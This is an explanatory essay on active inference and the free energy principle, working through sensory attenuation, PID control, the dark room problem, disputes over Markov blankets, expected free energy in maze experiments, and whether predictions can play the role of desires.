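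The phenomenon is about as well established as anything in this field, but it is less certain that reduced precision causes it. In the simulations of Brown and colleagues, attenuation makes the subject less certain about a force without making its best estimate much smaller. To produce an illusion, they assume that people report the value they are 90 per cent confident the force exceeds. If a person estimates two forces at 2 newtons, one with a standard deviation of 0.25 and the other of 0.75, they would report 1.68 and 1.04 newtons. With this assumption, the simulated forces closely resembled the published ones. When Brown and colleagues switched attenuation off and made the higher-level predictions about 55 times as precise, the simulated subject matched forces accurately, as patients tend to do, but also inferred a non-existent outside force pushing back, which they compare to a delusion.

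Valè and colleagues say that the assumption about uncertain forces seems ad hoc and conflicts with other research on perception. They also point out that the simulations ran the task backwards, by adjusting an outside force to match an earlier self-made one. They propose instead that the brain uses a copy of the motor command to predict the touch, then divides the sensation by a factor that varies from trial to trial. If so, direct presses should vary more than slider presses even when the average force is the same, and they did in every dataset. In data from another experiment, 16 people pressed through a device that halved, preserved or doubled their force. Attenuation hardly changed, although the pressing finger's effort varied fourfold, so it seems to depend on the force that people expect to feel.

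*Predictive attenuation of touch and tactile gating are distinct perceptual phenomena* (Kilteni and Ehrsson, 2022) reports the most direct test of the precision account. Its 24 participants judged which of two taps on the left index finger was stronger. A motor delivered the first tap, either on its own or in response to a tap by the participant's right hand, while the left arm was either moving or still. Self-made taps felt about a quarter of a newton weaker than 2-newton taps from the motor alone, but participants could tell forces apart just as well. When the left arm moved, they became worse at telling forces apart, whether or not they had made the tap themselves, and the taps felt only slightly weaker. The two effects added together without interacting.

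A loss of precision should have made self-made taps harder to discriminate, so this result counts against the precision account of the force-matching illusion. Kilteni and Ehrsson also find it puzzling that moving the right hand should reduce precision in a still left hand. They think active inference may well explain the other effect, the duller sense of touch in a moving limb. Brown and colleagues had argued that a copy of the motor command cannot explain why people also miss outside touches during a movement, or even up to 400 milliseconds before it. If the two effects are separate, each side may be right about one of them. *Modelling sensory attenuation as Bayesian causal inference across two datasets* presents a newer model that still relies on inference, but in which the brain infers whether it caused the touch itself.

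### PID control and the missing estimator

In the room, the agent with equal precisions adds half the difference between 20 and the reading. It therefore acts the same as the proportional controller with a gain of 0.5 and has the same weakness. If the room loses 1 degree per step, the temperature settles at 18, while the agent believes it is 19.

The shortfall disappears if the agent's action is the heater's setting and the slope of F determines how the setting changes. Each step then adds something to the setting for as long as an error remains, so the setting becomes a running total of past errors. By itself this would make the room swing back and forth, but the agent can also have predictions about how fast the reading changes, and how fast that rate changes. If e is the error, the rule becomes

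change in setting = k₁e + k₂(change in e) + k₃(change in the change in e)

Adding up these changes over time gives a setting equal to k₁ times the sum of the errors, plus k₂ times the current error, plus k₃ times its latest change. Engineers call this PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative, and use it in devices such as motors and thermostats. The gains k₁, k₂ and k₃ correspond to the precisions of the three predictions if the belief stays fixed on the target and the agent treats its action as affecting all three predictions equally.

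Baltieri and Buckley (2019) worked out this connection in *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*, arguing that a general theory of living systems must explain its relation to control methods that biologists already use, including PID models of how bacteria steer. The review *Predictive Coding* (2021) adds that the equivalence makes the hidden assumptions of PID control explicit and suggests how to extend the method when an engineer knows more about the system. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021) derives PI control, which omits the derivative term, as a limiting case.

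The two controllers are equivalent in behaviour, so either can be described in the other's terms. An ordinary PID controller treats 20 as a setting, which can't be false, while the active inference version treats it as a prediction, which is false until the room warms up. Since both send the same signals to the heater, we can't tell from their success whether goals are predictions.

Active inference differs from optimal control in design. In optimal control, the separation principle lets an engineer build the estimator without knowing the goal, but as *The modularity of action and perception revisited using control theory* (2018) points out, the estimator then needs an accurate copy of every motor command. An active inference agent doesn't need this copy. It uses one model to produce both the estimate and the prediction that drives the action, so it has no separate estimator that an engineer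 could reuse for another goal.

In their paper on nonmodular architectures, Baltieri and Buckley compared the two designs on a simulated 1-kilogram block that slides without friction and has to stop at a target. The LQG agents estimated the block's motion well and stopped it from all five random starting points. But when a steady outside force missing from their model began to push the block, it drifted off target and their estimates became inaccurate. The active inference agent's model contained an imaginary spring that pulled the block to the target and an imaginary damper that slowed it down. This agent withstood unknown forces, even though its estimates were very inaccurate.

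The comparison is less favourable to active inference than it looks. Baltieri and Buckley show that the robustness comes from integral control, which their LQG agents lacked. An engineer who expected an unknown force would add it to the estimator as another hidden variable, as with the unknown heat loss. The more distinctive result is that the agent with the false model depends on that model being false, whereas an LQG agent works best when its model is right. If someone corrected the false model by removing the spring, the agent would have no reason to go to the target.

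### The dark room

One objection to active inference is that an agent that only wants to avoid surprise might do best to stay in a dark, silent room, which people and animals mostly don't do. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) reply in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* that surprise depends on the agent's model. Evolution has given most animals models in which they eat, explore and keep warm, so a dark room soon becomes very surprising to them. An animal that evolved to live in dark places would stay.

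The answer requires the agent's model to make darkness less probable than any single lit scene, which is a stronger expectation than it first appears to need. Suppose the model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and divides the rest equally among the scenes of a lit world. If there are four scenes, each has a surprise of about 2 bits and darkness has 6.6, so the agent leaves the dark. If there are a thousand, each has a surprise of about 10 bits, so the agent is better off in the dark, even though it expects to be there only 1 per cent of the time.

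The agent must also not learn too well from being in the dark. Suppose its expectations carry the same weight as 100 past observations, one of them dark. After 100 more observations, all dark, the probability it assigns to darkness rises to about a half, and the surprise of darkness falls to 1 bit. An ordinary prediction would adapt in this way, and the agent would stay in the dark. The prediction that it will get out has to hold despite the evidence, like the prediction of 20 degrees in the cold room.

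Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, doubted that appeals to built-in expectations solve the problem. An agent can still minimise prediction error by choosing an environment where nothing happens, and if theorists answer every such case by adding a suitable expectation, the theory can accommodate whatever people do. They saw this as a warning about any theory that tries to explain the whole mind by a single aim. The objection is strong against the bare claim that agents minimise surprise, because that claim predicts nothing until someone specifies the model. It is weaker when researchers can identify the expectation independently, as with body temperature, where physiology fixes the range an animal must stay in. Seth, Millidge and colleagues replied in *Curious Inferences* (2020) that active inference agents also seek information. However, this depends on how the agents score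 future plans, which the free energy of present observations does not cover.

### Things that persist

Friston also makes a much broader claim, the free energy principle. Anything that continues to exist as the same kind of thing must keep returning to a limited range of states. A living fish, for example, is nearly always in water. These states are probable for that kind of thing, so they have low surprise, and one can describe the thing as though it were avoiding surprise. Over a long period, average surprise is the entropy of the thing's sensory states. Pezzulo and colleagues say that minimising free energy lets an organism resist the forces that would disperse it. Friston extended the argument to physical things in general in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019).

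The argument also needs a boundary between a thing and its surroundings. Friston borrowed the Markov blanket from statistics for this purpose. It is a set of variables that, once known, makes two other sets independent of each other. In the room, the blanket might be the thermometer reading and the heater setting. If we know both, learning the controller's internal state gives us no more information about the room.

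Internal and external states can still be related through the blanket. Suppose room temperatures have a mean of 20 and a variance of 1, the thermometer's error has a variance of 1, and a device stores each reading with some further random error. When the reading is 22, the room is at 21 on average and the stored number is 22 on average. An observer can pair these averages in a table and interpret a stored average of 22 as a belief that the room is at 21, which is what Bayes' rule gives. The device only copies readings with some error, and the Bayesian calculation is in the observer's table. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021) develops the general theory of such pairings.

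The principle also identifies a system's goals by what usually happens, so it has the same problem as the 1943 definition of purpose. If a proportional controller is set to 20 degrees but keeps a leaky room at 18, both would give its goal as 18 rather than 20.

### Disputes about the proof

Critics have questioned whether the mathematics supports even this as-if inference. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), Biehl, Pollock and Kanai found that different papers define the Markov blanket in non-equivalent ways. They also gave counterexamples to a central lemma in the original argument, and showed that where the lemma does hold, the belief attributed to the system must equal the exact conditional distribution. They concluded that the interpretation as Bayesian inference was not sufficiently justified. Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied in *Some Interesting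 Observations on the Free Energy Principle* (2021). They treated the counterexamples as a problem for an early formulation and discussed when the inference is exact and when it is approximate.

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley tested the argument on simple linear systems with random disturbances. They found that its conditions held only for a narrow range of parameters, and that one of its main steps depends on confusing two averages.

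A building can illustrate both difficulties. Two identical rooms open onto a corridor that is too large for them to affect. The corridor's temperature varies randomly but tends to return to 20 degrees, at a rate in degrees per hour equal to its distance from 20. Each room warms or cools towards the corridor's temperature, at an hourly rate equal to the gap between them. The rooms don't influence each other, but they have followed the same corridor for so long that they are at the same temperature. That temperature depends on the corridor's recent past as well as its present, so someone who knows only that the corridor is now at 22 degrees can still learn one room's temperature by measuring the other's. The corridor is therefore not a Markov blanket between the rooms, even though neither directly influences the other.

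The second difficulty is that the step Aguilera and colleagues criticise treats two different rates as equal. The first is the average rate at which the rooms' temperatures change. When the corridor is at 22 degrees, the rooms lag behind at 21 on average, and they are warming by 1 degree an hour on average. The second is the rate at which the average room temperature for a given corridor temperature changes as the corridor warms or cools. That average is halfway between the corridor temperature and 20. At 22 degrees the corridor can be expected to cool by 2 degrees an hour, so the average is falling by 1 degree an hour.

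Defenders of the principle accepted parts of the criticism. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, accepted that there was an ambiguity about how the most probable state moves, but thought the critics had misread the relation between surprise and free energy. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, called the critics' derivations largely correct but not fatal to the principle. He agreed that a version based on momentary states is inappropriate for certain simple systems, and conjectured that one based on whole paths through time would restore the principle's explanatory power. A path-based version is a reasonable thing to try, since the problem in the corridor example comes from ignoring history, and later work has developed such versions. His concession also means that the earlier, state-based argument did not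 establish what its supporters had claimed for physical systems in general.

Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) raised a different objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. In statistics, a Markov blanket is part of a model that a scientist uses to make inferences. Friston's followers often treat it as a real boundary around a system that makes its own inferences, and Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the mathematics alone cannot justify this. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston replied in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022) that the principle is consistent as a theory of systems that look as if they were making inferences, and that using it this way does not confuse a model with the thing modelled. But they thereby give up the claim that matters most for a theory of agents, which is that the system actually makes inferences. The device that copies readings also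 looks as if it were making inferences, yet correcting the observer's table would not change what it does, whereas correcting the prediction of 20 degrees in the cold room would switch off the heater.

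## Expected free energy: one score for reaching goals and for learning

Variational free energy scores a belief against an observation the agent has already made. To plan, an agent has to compare observations it has not made yet, some of which would teach it more than others. In 2015, Friston and colleagues introduced a second quantity, expected free energy, which gives each plan a single score for both how well the plan is expected to serve the agent's goal and how much the agent is expected to learn from it.

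### Two ways to split the score

Let u be a plan, x the state it leads to and y the resulting observation. Q(x | u) is the agent's forecast of the state, Q(x | y, u) is what it would believe after seeing y, and p*(y) is a goal prior over observations. The expected free energy G(u) is the average, over the states and observations that the agent forecasts, of

log Q(x | u) − log Q(x | y, u) − log p*(y)

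A lower score is better, and the agent gives each plan a probability proportional to e to the power of −G.

The last term is the surprise of the observation under the goal prior. The first two terms compare the agent's belief before and after the observation, and their average is minus the expected information gain, which is the average KL divergence of the new belief from the old one. Therefore

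G = (average surprise under the goal prior) − (expected information gain)

The information gain can also be written as the entropy of the forecast observations minus the average entropy they would have if the agent knew the state. Substituting this and regrouping gives

G = KL(forecast observations ‖ goal prior) + (average entropy of the observation, given the state)

The first term is called risk and the second ambiguity.

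For example, suppose that after a step with the heater off, the room with two possible temperatures is at 18 degrees with probability 0.4. The thermometer is right four times in five, so the agent expects a reading of "low" with probability 0.44 and "fine" with probability 0.56. The goal prior gives 0.9 to "fine" and 0.1 to "low". Using natural logarithms, the average surprise is 1.072 and the information gain is 0.186. Subtracting the second from the first gives a G of about 0.89. Splitting G into risk and ambiguity instead gives 0.386 and 0.500, which add up to the same total.

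### Where the information term comes from

Proponents usually derive the score from the free energy principle. They argue that if agents minimise free energy by nature, an agent can consistently expect to follow only plans that minimise its future free energy. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) accept that this argument needs some measure of future free energy but deny that expected free energy is the obvious one.

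Present free energy uses the agent's belief after the observation. The natural extension, they argue, keeps that belief and averages over the observations the agent expects. They call the result the free energy of the future. Expected free energy uses the belief before the observation instead, and the two scores differ by exactly the expected information gain:

expected free energy = free energy of the future − information gain

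Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term was built into expected free energy, not derived from variational inference. In their analysis, extending variational free energy directly to future observations gives the free energy of the future, which discourages exploration. In perception, free energy includes a penalty for moving the belief far from the prior. In planning, this becomes a penalty for observations that would change the agent's beliefs. For example, a cue that reveals which of two equally likely arms of a maze holds a reward provides log 2, or about 0.69, of information. This information makes the cue score worse under the free energy of the future and better under expected free energy.

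The penalty appears when the goal changes the probability of an observation given the state. If both scores instead use the goal prior p*(y) together with the agent's ordinary way of interpreting observations, the free energy of the future is the average surprise under the goal prior, and the agent is indifferent to information as such. In either case, minimising the free energy of the future gives the agent no reason to seek information for its own sake.

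Millidge and colleagues also propose a replacement, in which an agent tries to make the future it predicts as similar as possible to the future it desires. The agent uses an accurate model to predict the future and a biased copy to represent the desired one, and minimises the KL divergence between them. Using separate models avoids the problem in the cold room example, where a single model that contained the goal distorted the estimate of the temperature. The new score contains the same information term as expected free energy and reduces to ordinary free energy once the observation is known, so perception and planning share one objective.

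However, the replacement equals expected free energy without the ambiguity term. If the agent's inferences are exact, only the risk is left, so the agent tries to match the goal prior instead of getting the best outcome as often as possible. The same thing happened when Wentworth's description length lost its entropy term.

### Whether the forms agree

Expected free energy has other published forms, some of which put the goal prior on states instead of observations. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues examine whether four of the forms can be derived from one definition. They find that risk over observations plus ambiguity always equals the form with goal value and information gain. Risk over states plus ambiguity equals a fourth form, which uses the entropy of future states. This second pair is only an upper bound on the first pair.

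Part of the difficulty is that an agent's preferences about observations may not be consistent with any preferences about states. The thermometer above shows "fine" at most 80 per cent of the time, even in a room that is always at 20 degrees. A goal of seeing "fine" 90 per cent of the time would require the room to be at 20 degrees with an impossible probability of 7/6. In Champion and colleagues' example, the required probabilities are 2 and −1. Starting with preferences about states always avoids this problem, but when a system learns its own internal states with a neural network, the designer may not know which ones to prefer.

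Agents can behave differently under the two kinds of risk, a possibility Champion and colleagues leave open. Suppose the goal is to be at 20 degrees with probability 0.9 and at 18 with probability 0.1, which means the thermometer should read "fine" 74 per cent of the time. One action guarantees 20 degrees, and another gives 20 degrees with probability 0.75 and 18 otherwise. Both actions have the same ambiguity, because the thermometer is equally reliable at either temperature. The risk over observations is 0.010 for the guarantee and 0.020 for the gamble, so an agent using that risk takes the guarantee. The risk over states is 0.105 for the guarantee and 0.092 for the gamble, so an agent using that risk gambles.

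The form with risk over states can also make an agent prefer a less informative observation. An agent might be able to read either the working thermometer or one that is stuck on "fine". If its choice doesn't affect the temperature, the risk is the same for both, but the stuck one has no ambiguity because its reading is always the same. With the room at 18 degrees with probability 0.4, as before, the score is 0.31 for the stuck thermometer and 0.81 for the working one.

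According to Champion and colleagues, proponents have justified only the definition with risk over states, by assuming that the agent will reach its preferred distribution of states. The definition with risk over observations accounts for all four forms if an upper bound counts as close enough, but nobody has rigorously justified it. Friston and colleagues showed in 2023 that all the forms coincide in systems with almost no random fluctuations. But in such systems the state is practically visible and the ambiguity term contributes almost nothing.

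### The repairs of 2026

Two papers from 2026 try to derive the minimisation of expected free energy from that of ordinary variational free energy. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) multiply the agent's generative model by a goal prior and three "epistemic priors". The first epistemic prior favours plans that leave many future states open, the second favours states with predictable observations, and the third favours observations that would help the agent learn unknown parameters, such as which arm holds the reward. Minimising the free energy of this extended model then amounts to minimising the plan's expected free energy plus a penalty for changing beliefs.

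The proof works by listing the terms in which the two quantities differ and choosing the three factors so that these terms become constant. Nuijten and colleagues say that they constructed the priors to give this result. The same method would work for any other score, since multiplying a model by e to the power of minus a score always adds the average score to the free energy. The epistemic priors are unusual because they depend on beliefs that the agent is still working out, so the agent has to find beliefs and priors that fit each other. Standard optimisation managed this in all the paper's tests.

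Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, leaves the generative model without epistemic priors and adds a constraint. The agent minimises a form of free energy suited to networks of local calculations, but its expected information gain must reach a set minimum. The standard way to solve such a problem is to give information a price, called a multiplier, that is just high enough to meet the requirement. The probability of a plan is then proportional to its prior probability times the exponential of

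(average log goal prior) + γ × (expected information gain)

where γ is the multiplier. If γ is 1, this is exactly the rule from expected free energy. If the agent would learn enough anyway, γ is 0 and the information term disappears.

Kouw proves that without the constraint, only the goal and the prior over plans remain, so all of the agent's information-seeking comes from the constraint. He argues that a demand for information constrains the result of inference and shouldn't be treated as knowledge about the world. This seems a fair objection to epistemic priors.

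The minimum amount of information the agent must gain is harder to defend. Kouw sets it equal to the entropy of the goal prior to avoid tuning it. A goal prior of 0.9 and 0.1 then requires 0.33 nats of information, while one of 0.5 and 0.5 requires 0.69, so an agent with no preference between outcomes has to learn the most. The derivation doesn't make γ equal to 1 either. Both papers thus assume the information term rather than derive it. Still, they let engineers plan with expected free energy using standard inference algorithms, and Kouw's multiplier makes the weight on information explicit.

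### A two-arm maze without the information term

Whether an agent needs the term at all is a separate question. Take the T-shaped maze again, this time with nothing in the wrong arm. The goal prior is 0.9 for finding the reward and 0.1 for finding nothing, and the agent has no preference about the cue itself. Leaving out the information term, guessing an arm scores

0.5 × log 0.9 + 0.5 × log 0.1 = −1.20

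where a higher score is better. Looking at the cue and then entering the correct arm scores log 0.9, or −0.11. A planner over beliefs, which uses Bellman's equation to take account of what it will know later, therefore looks at the cue first although its score contains only the goal.

The information term adds 0.69 to both courses of action, because entering an arm reveals where the reward is as surely as the cue does. The difference between their scores therefore stays the same. The cue is better because the agent can use the information before it chooses an arm. A planner that scores only fixed plans again doesn't count this advantage.

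A fair test of the information term would therefore compare an agent that has the term with one that plans over beliefs and has the same goal but lacks the term.

### What the maze experiments compared

Nuijten and colleagues compared five methods on up to three tasks. "Marginal inference" conditions on the goal in the ordinary way and is prone to the optimism error. "Planning inference" uses the correction by Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues. Neither has an information term. "Sophisticated inference", an earlier method of Friston's, searches through the agent's possible future beliefs and scores them by expected free energy. Another method scores fixed plans by expected free energy.

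| Method | T-maze | Reactivity Maze | DoorKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic priors | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Marginal inference | 48% | 0% | 4% |
| Planning inference | 52% | 17% | 89% |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 94% | not applicable |
| Fixed plans, expected free energy | 100% | 61% | not applicable |

The figures are success rates over 200 episodes for each of the two mazes and 100 for DoorKey. In the T-maze, the agent moved between neighbouring locations and planned four steps ahead. The three methods with an information term visited the cue in every episode, and the other two never did. Those two succeeded in 48 and 52 per cent of episodes, which add up to 100 because each method always chose the same arm and the two happened to choose different arms. In this version, the agent's model treats only the cue as informative, so the information term does favour the cue over the arms.

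The Reactivity Maze adds random movement. A hidden variable determines which location is worth 1 at the end, the wrong locations are worth −1, and the agent can settle for a safe place worth 0.33. Moves are reliable only if a control knob is at its highest setting. After visiting the cue, the agent lands in a random location and has to adapt its next move. With marginal inference, the agent always chose the safe place. With fixed plans, it visited the cue in only 66 per cent of episodes. Nuijten and colleagues attribute this to the fixed-plan method being unable to account for the agent's ability to react later.

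They also conclude that epistemic priors are necessary for reliable information-seeking. The results support this only for the kind of agent they tested. In their model, a planned action can depend on the agent's location but not on what the cue showed, so without an information term the agent cannot represent the cue's benefit. It can use the cue only by planning again afterwards. A planner over beliefs would expect a reward of 1 from visiting the cue, 0.33 from the safe place and 0 from a blind guess, so it would visit the cue if it looked far enough ahead. None of the five methods plans this way. Sophisticated inference comes closest, but its score includes the information term, so its success doesn't show whether the term was needed.

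DoorKey is a larger task in which the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. It sees only the nine squares around it and doesn't know where the key and the door are. The information term made no difference to the success rate, which Nuijten and colleagues explain by saying that the agent sees the key and the door as it moves around anyway. The agent took 30.7 steps on average with the term and 27.3 without it. The main achievement was running the method at all, because the two older methods need a complete list of states and observations, and this task has too many to list.

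### Kouw's comparison with Q-MDP

Kouw compared his agent with standard expected free energy and with Q-MDP. Q-MDP averages the value of each action over the agent's current belief, but assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after that action without the agent having to gather information. It therefore assigns no value to information and cannot substitute for a method that plans over beliefs.

In a T-maze where the better arm gave a reward 98 per cent of the time, both agents with an information term visited the cue and reached that arm in all 200 trials. Q-MDP reached it in 82 per cent of trials. When Kouw fixed γ at 1 and gave the two agents with an information term the same goal prior, they assigned the same probability to every plan, to within rounding error.

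The second task was a grid with the cue at the end of a side corridor. Kouw's agent always visited the cue and reached the rewarding goal in 84 per cent of 200 trials. An agent using standard expected free energy never visited the cue and succeeded in 45 per cent, while a Q-MDP agent succeeded in 37 per cent. The goal prior gave a probability of 0.001 both to a loss and to receiving nothing. Each step without a reward therefore added 6.9 to the score to be minimised, the same as a loss, whereas the information from a step at the cue could subtract at most 0.69. As a result, a blind guess could hardly score worse than waiting. When Kouw changed the preferences so that a loss was worse than waiting, the standard agent visited the cue every time and failed in only one of 200 trials. The balance between reaching goals and gathering information thus depended heavily on how he specified the goal.

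Kouw's own agent was also far from the balance that expected free energy prescribes. The minimum he had set was higher than any plan could reach, so γ rose to its upper limit of 1,000. At that weight, the agent collects all the information it can before it pursues its goal. It failed mostly by wandering in the corridor after it had seen the cue, because no six-step plan led from there to a goal. When Kouw tried a range of lower minimums, γ went from 0 through 1 to the limit, and the agent went from guessing blindly to visiting the cue every time.

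This task also illustrates how an information term can replace longer planning, as *Math for AI safety* suggests. The agent took about 12 steps to reach a goal by way of the cue but planned only six steps ahead, so it couldn't have foreseen that the cue would help.

In the last task, this shortcut made the agent less accurate. The agent could either visit a cue that showed where the reward was or try a gate whose effect it didn't know. Kouw's agent tried the gate in each of the first 29 trials, then guessed at the goal and was right in 34 per cent of them. It then switched to the cue and was right in every later trial. An agent that knew from the start how the gate worked never used it and was always right, so learning about the gate didn't help the agent reach the reward. An agent using standard expected free energy, which gives information less weight, last tried the gate in trial 15. It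 was right in 95.5 per cent of all 200 trials, compared with 90.5 per cent for Kouw's agent.

### Whether expected utility is a special case

Da Costa and colleagues claimed in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) that active inference "englobes the principles of expected utility theory". Kuhn calls this the subsumption thesis. The thesis is true if every option offers the same information gain. In that case, with a goal prior built from a utility function in the usual way, G equals a constant minus the expected utility, so the options rank the same under both theories.

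Minimizing expected free energy, G, is not generally equivalent to maximizing expected utility, even when nothing is hidden. When the agent can see the state, the expected information gain equals the entropy of the outcome, so the agent values unpredictability. Suppose the goal prior is 0.9 for a reward and 0.1 for nothing, and the agent chooses between a sure reward and a gamble that gives the reward nine times in ten. The sure reward has an average surprise of 0.105 and no information gain, so G, the difference between them, is 0.105. The gamble has an average surprise of 0.325 and an information gain of 0.325, so G is 0, and the agent prefers the gamble. A sure failure has a G of 2.30, so the agent ranks the gamble above both of its possible outcomes. No utility function over the two outcomes can reproduce this ranking, because the expected utility of a gamble always lies between the utilities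 of its possible outcomes.

Sharper goals reduce the discrepancy, because they give the goal term more weight while the information gain can't exceed the logarithm of the number of states. In the example, the agent prefers the sure reward once the goal prior gives that reward a probability above about 0.963. Expected utility theory is therefore a limiting case of expected free energy, in which information only breaks ties. Kuhn accepts that active inference covers agents that maximise expected reward, but points out that economists' agents need not value rewards in proportion to their size.

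One of Kuhn's examples is a version of the T-maze that Da Costa and colleagues had used to argue against expected utility. The agent has two steps and can leave an arm after entering it. Guessing yields a total of 2 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong, while visiting the cue first yields 1 for certain. An agent whose utility is the reward itself is indifferent. If its utility is the square root of the reward, guessing is worth 0.71 on average and the cue is worth 1, so it visits the cue. Economists have long used such functions to describe caution, and Kuhn rejects the suggestion that they are arbitrary additions.

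Kuhn also works in the other direction, from expected utility to active inference. He starts with an agent that maximises utility under the same kind of penalty as in KL control, so its best distribution is the prior forecast weighted by the exponential of utility. He takes this distribution as the agent's goal, and the agent then minimises the divergence of its forecast from the goal. If the state is visible, this divergence is the expected free energy. If the state is hidden, the result is the replacement proposed by Millidge and colleagues, which lacks the ambiguity term. The derivation has to assume that the goal is the same for every action, which is a substantial assumption because the weighted forecast depends on the action.

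Even when the state is visible, the two theories agree about a cautious agent, such as the paraglider, only if her goal prior comes from her utility function. Kuhn thinks this would fit poorly with the aim, in active inference, of deriving agency from physics without reference to subjective preferences.

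## Whether a prediction can do the work of a desire

Active inference does without subjective preferences by treating what an agent wants as something it expects. Many philosophers think no expectation could replace a desire, because beliefs and desires relate to the world in opposite ways.

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) sets out the modern version of his view, which holds that explaining an action takes both a belief and a desire, that desires do not reduce to beliefs, and that only desires motivate. For example, believing there is coffee in the kitchen leads someone to go there only if she wants coffee.

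Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. In 1957, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both pieces of paper say "butter" but the basket contains margarine, the shopper should change what is in the basket, and the detective should change his record. A desire is like the shopping list and a belief is like the record. They can have the same content, but they differ in what should change when that content doesn't match the world.

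A prediction that also served as a desire would have to change to fit the evidence, yet stay fixed while the agent changed the world to match it. If evidence corrects the prediction, the agent loses its reason to act, but if evidence cannot correct it, the agent misjudges the world until its desire is met, as the active inference agent did when it took a room at 16 degrees to be at 18.

### Wanting what one does not expect

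A student thinks she has a one in ten chance of passing an exam, wants very much to pass, and studies. She can also apply for a place on another course. Applying counts as a loss of 1, and gains her 5 if she fails the exam. Since she thinks she has a nine in ten chance of failing, the average gain is 4.5, which is more than the loss, so she applies.

Suppose a single number has to be both her forecast and her goal. If it is 0.1, her forecast is accurate but she has no reason to study, because an agent that acts to make its predictions true would accept failing nine times in ten. If it is 0.9, she studies hard, but she also thinks her chance of failing is only one in ten, so the application seems worth 0.5 and she doesn't send it. The false forecast does harm because she also uses it for other decisions.

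Godfrey-Smith (2026), a philosopher of biology, objects to treating action as serving prediction at all. He thinks action is for getting things done, whether or not the results surprise the organism and even if it hardly registers them. For example, someone who leaves money to her nephew in a will wants him to have it after her death, and doesn't expect to observe this. A goal prior over her own observations cannot represent this desire, although a goal prior over states could.

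### Predictions that must resist the evidence

Most of the debate concerns predictive processing, a family of theories in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the errors. These theories usually explain action through active inference. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark wrote in 2020 that there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". Supporters and critics both call this view a desert landscape because it contains no separate goals, drives or rewards.

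In *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), the philosopher Colin Klein argues that such a theory cannot explain motivation. He says the proposed solutions to the dark room problem either conflict with the evidence or require an impractical amount of computation. In most versions of the theory, we perceive whatever the brain's best current hypothesis predicts. Klein also objects that, taken literally, this would mean a thirsty person reaches for a glass because she hallucinates that it is already in her hand, which he calls absurd. He thinks predicting actions instead of goal states would avoid this problem, because the organism could then represent both its situation and its progress accurately.

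*Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) similarly argues that one state cannot represent both that my hand is by my side and that I would like it to be holding a mug. Active inference deals with this by giving the prediction more weight than the sensory evidence during movement, but a prediction that can outweigh the evidence cannot also respond to it as a belief should. Yet people can watch their hand as they reach and correct the movement if something disturbs it. This is strong evidence against the idea that perception is completely suspended during movement, but weaker evidence against the idea that the sensory signal is only partly reduced, since some of it would still be available for corrections.

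Yon and colleagues also mention two clinical conditions. People with a drug addiction can feel a strong compulsion to take a substance that they expect not to enjoy, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder can feel a strong urge to do things that they believe will have no effect. Both cases count against a theory in which expected pleasure or usefulness drives action. They are less of a problem for active inference, in which action is driven by predictions about what the person will do or sense. Someone with an addiction may well predict, correctly, that she will take the drug again. The student is a harder case because she predicts the opposite of what she wants.

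Klein develops a different argument in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), which Junker and colleagues summarise. It starts from the philosopher David Lewis's remark that "any values can go with any credences". Suppose someone drinks because she predicts "when I am thirsty, I drink water". This prediction must resist ordinary evidence, or a long thirst without water would weaken it when she most needs to drink. But if she learns that the water is contaminated, she should drop it at once. One could build this exception into the prediction, but it would take a vast number of exceptions to cover every situation she might meet. On Hume's view, she keeps her other beliefs and simply comes to prefer bottled drinks.

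The contaminated water is perhaps not the best example, because a theory of predictions can accommodate it. She has learned a fact about the water, and the theory can treat only a general prediction, such as "I stay healthy", as resistant to evidence. The prediction that she will drink tap water can then change like any other belief. Changes in what someone wants for its own sake are harder for the theory to handle. She can tire of a favourite food even if no fact about its effects has changed, and the theory then has to explain what altered a prediction that was supposed to resist revision.

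Klein also doubts that it is practical for a brain to work only with errors. In *Predictive Processing* (2020), a short unpublished letter, he imagines opening the front door and finding an elephant. If the signal sent to the higher levels of the brain indicates only that their guess was wrong, they need many more guesses. A parent who offers a toddler one snack at a time from 16 possibilities, with only yes or no for an answer, needs 8.5 offers on average. An animal facing a lion has no time for a long series of guesses. If the signal instead describes the whole difference between the guess and the elephant, it takes as much capacity as describing the elephant. Klein accepts that predictive models work well for some tasks, such as motor control, so this is a reason to doubt only the universal theory.

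### Clark's single construct

The philosopher Andy Clark replies in *Beyond desire?* (2019) that the worry is misplaced. He thinks desires are webs of prior beliefs that shape the brain's predictions, some of which cause actions, and he accepts that "a single construct here plays the role of belief and desire". According to Junker and colleagues, Clark's view is that the predictions that drive action are counterfactual ones about what the agent would observe if it acted, and that their precision determines how strongly they motivate the agent.

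This gives Clark an answer about the student. She can forecast that she will probably fail and also have a counterfactual prediction of opening a letter that says she has passed. The forecast responds to her practice results, while the counterfactual prediction keeps her studying despite them. But the two predictions now have opposite directions of fit. They are a single construct in that both are probability distributions with a precision, just as the shopper's list and the detective's record are both words on paper. Hume's followers would still count them as different constructs, because the agent responds differently to a mismatch with each.

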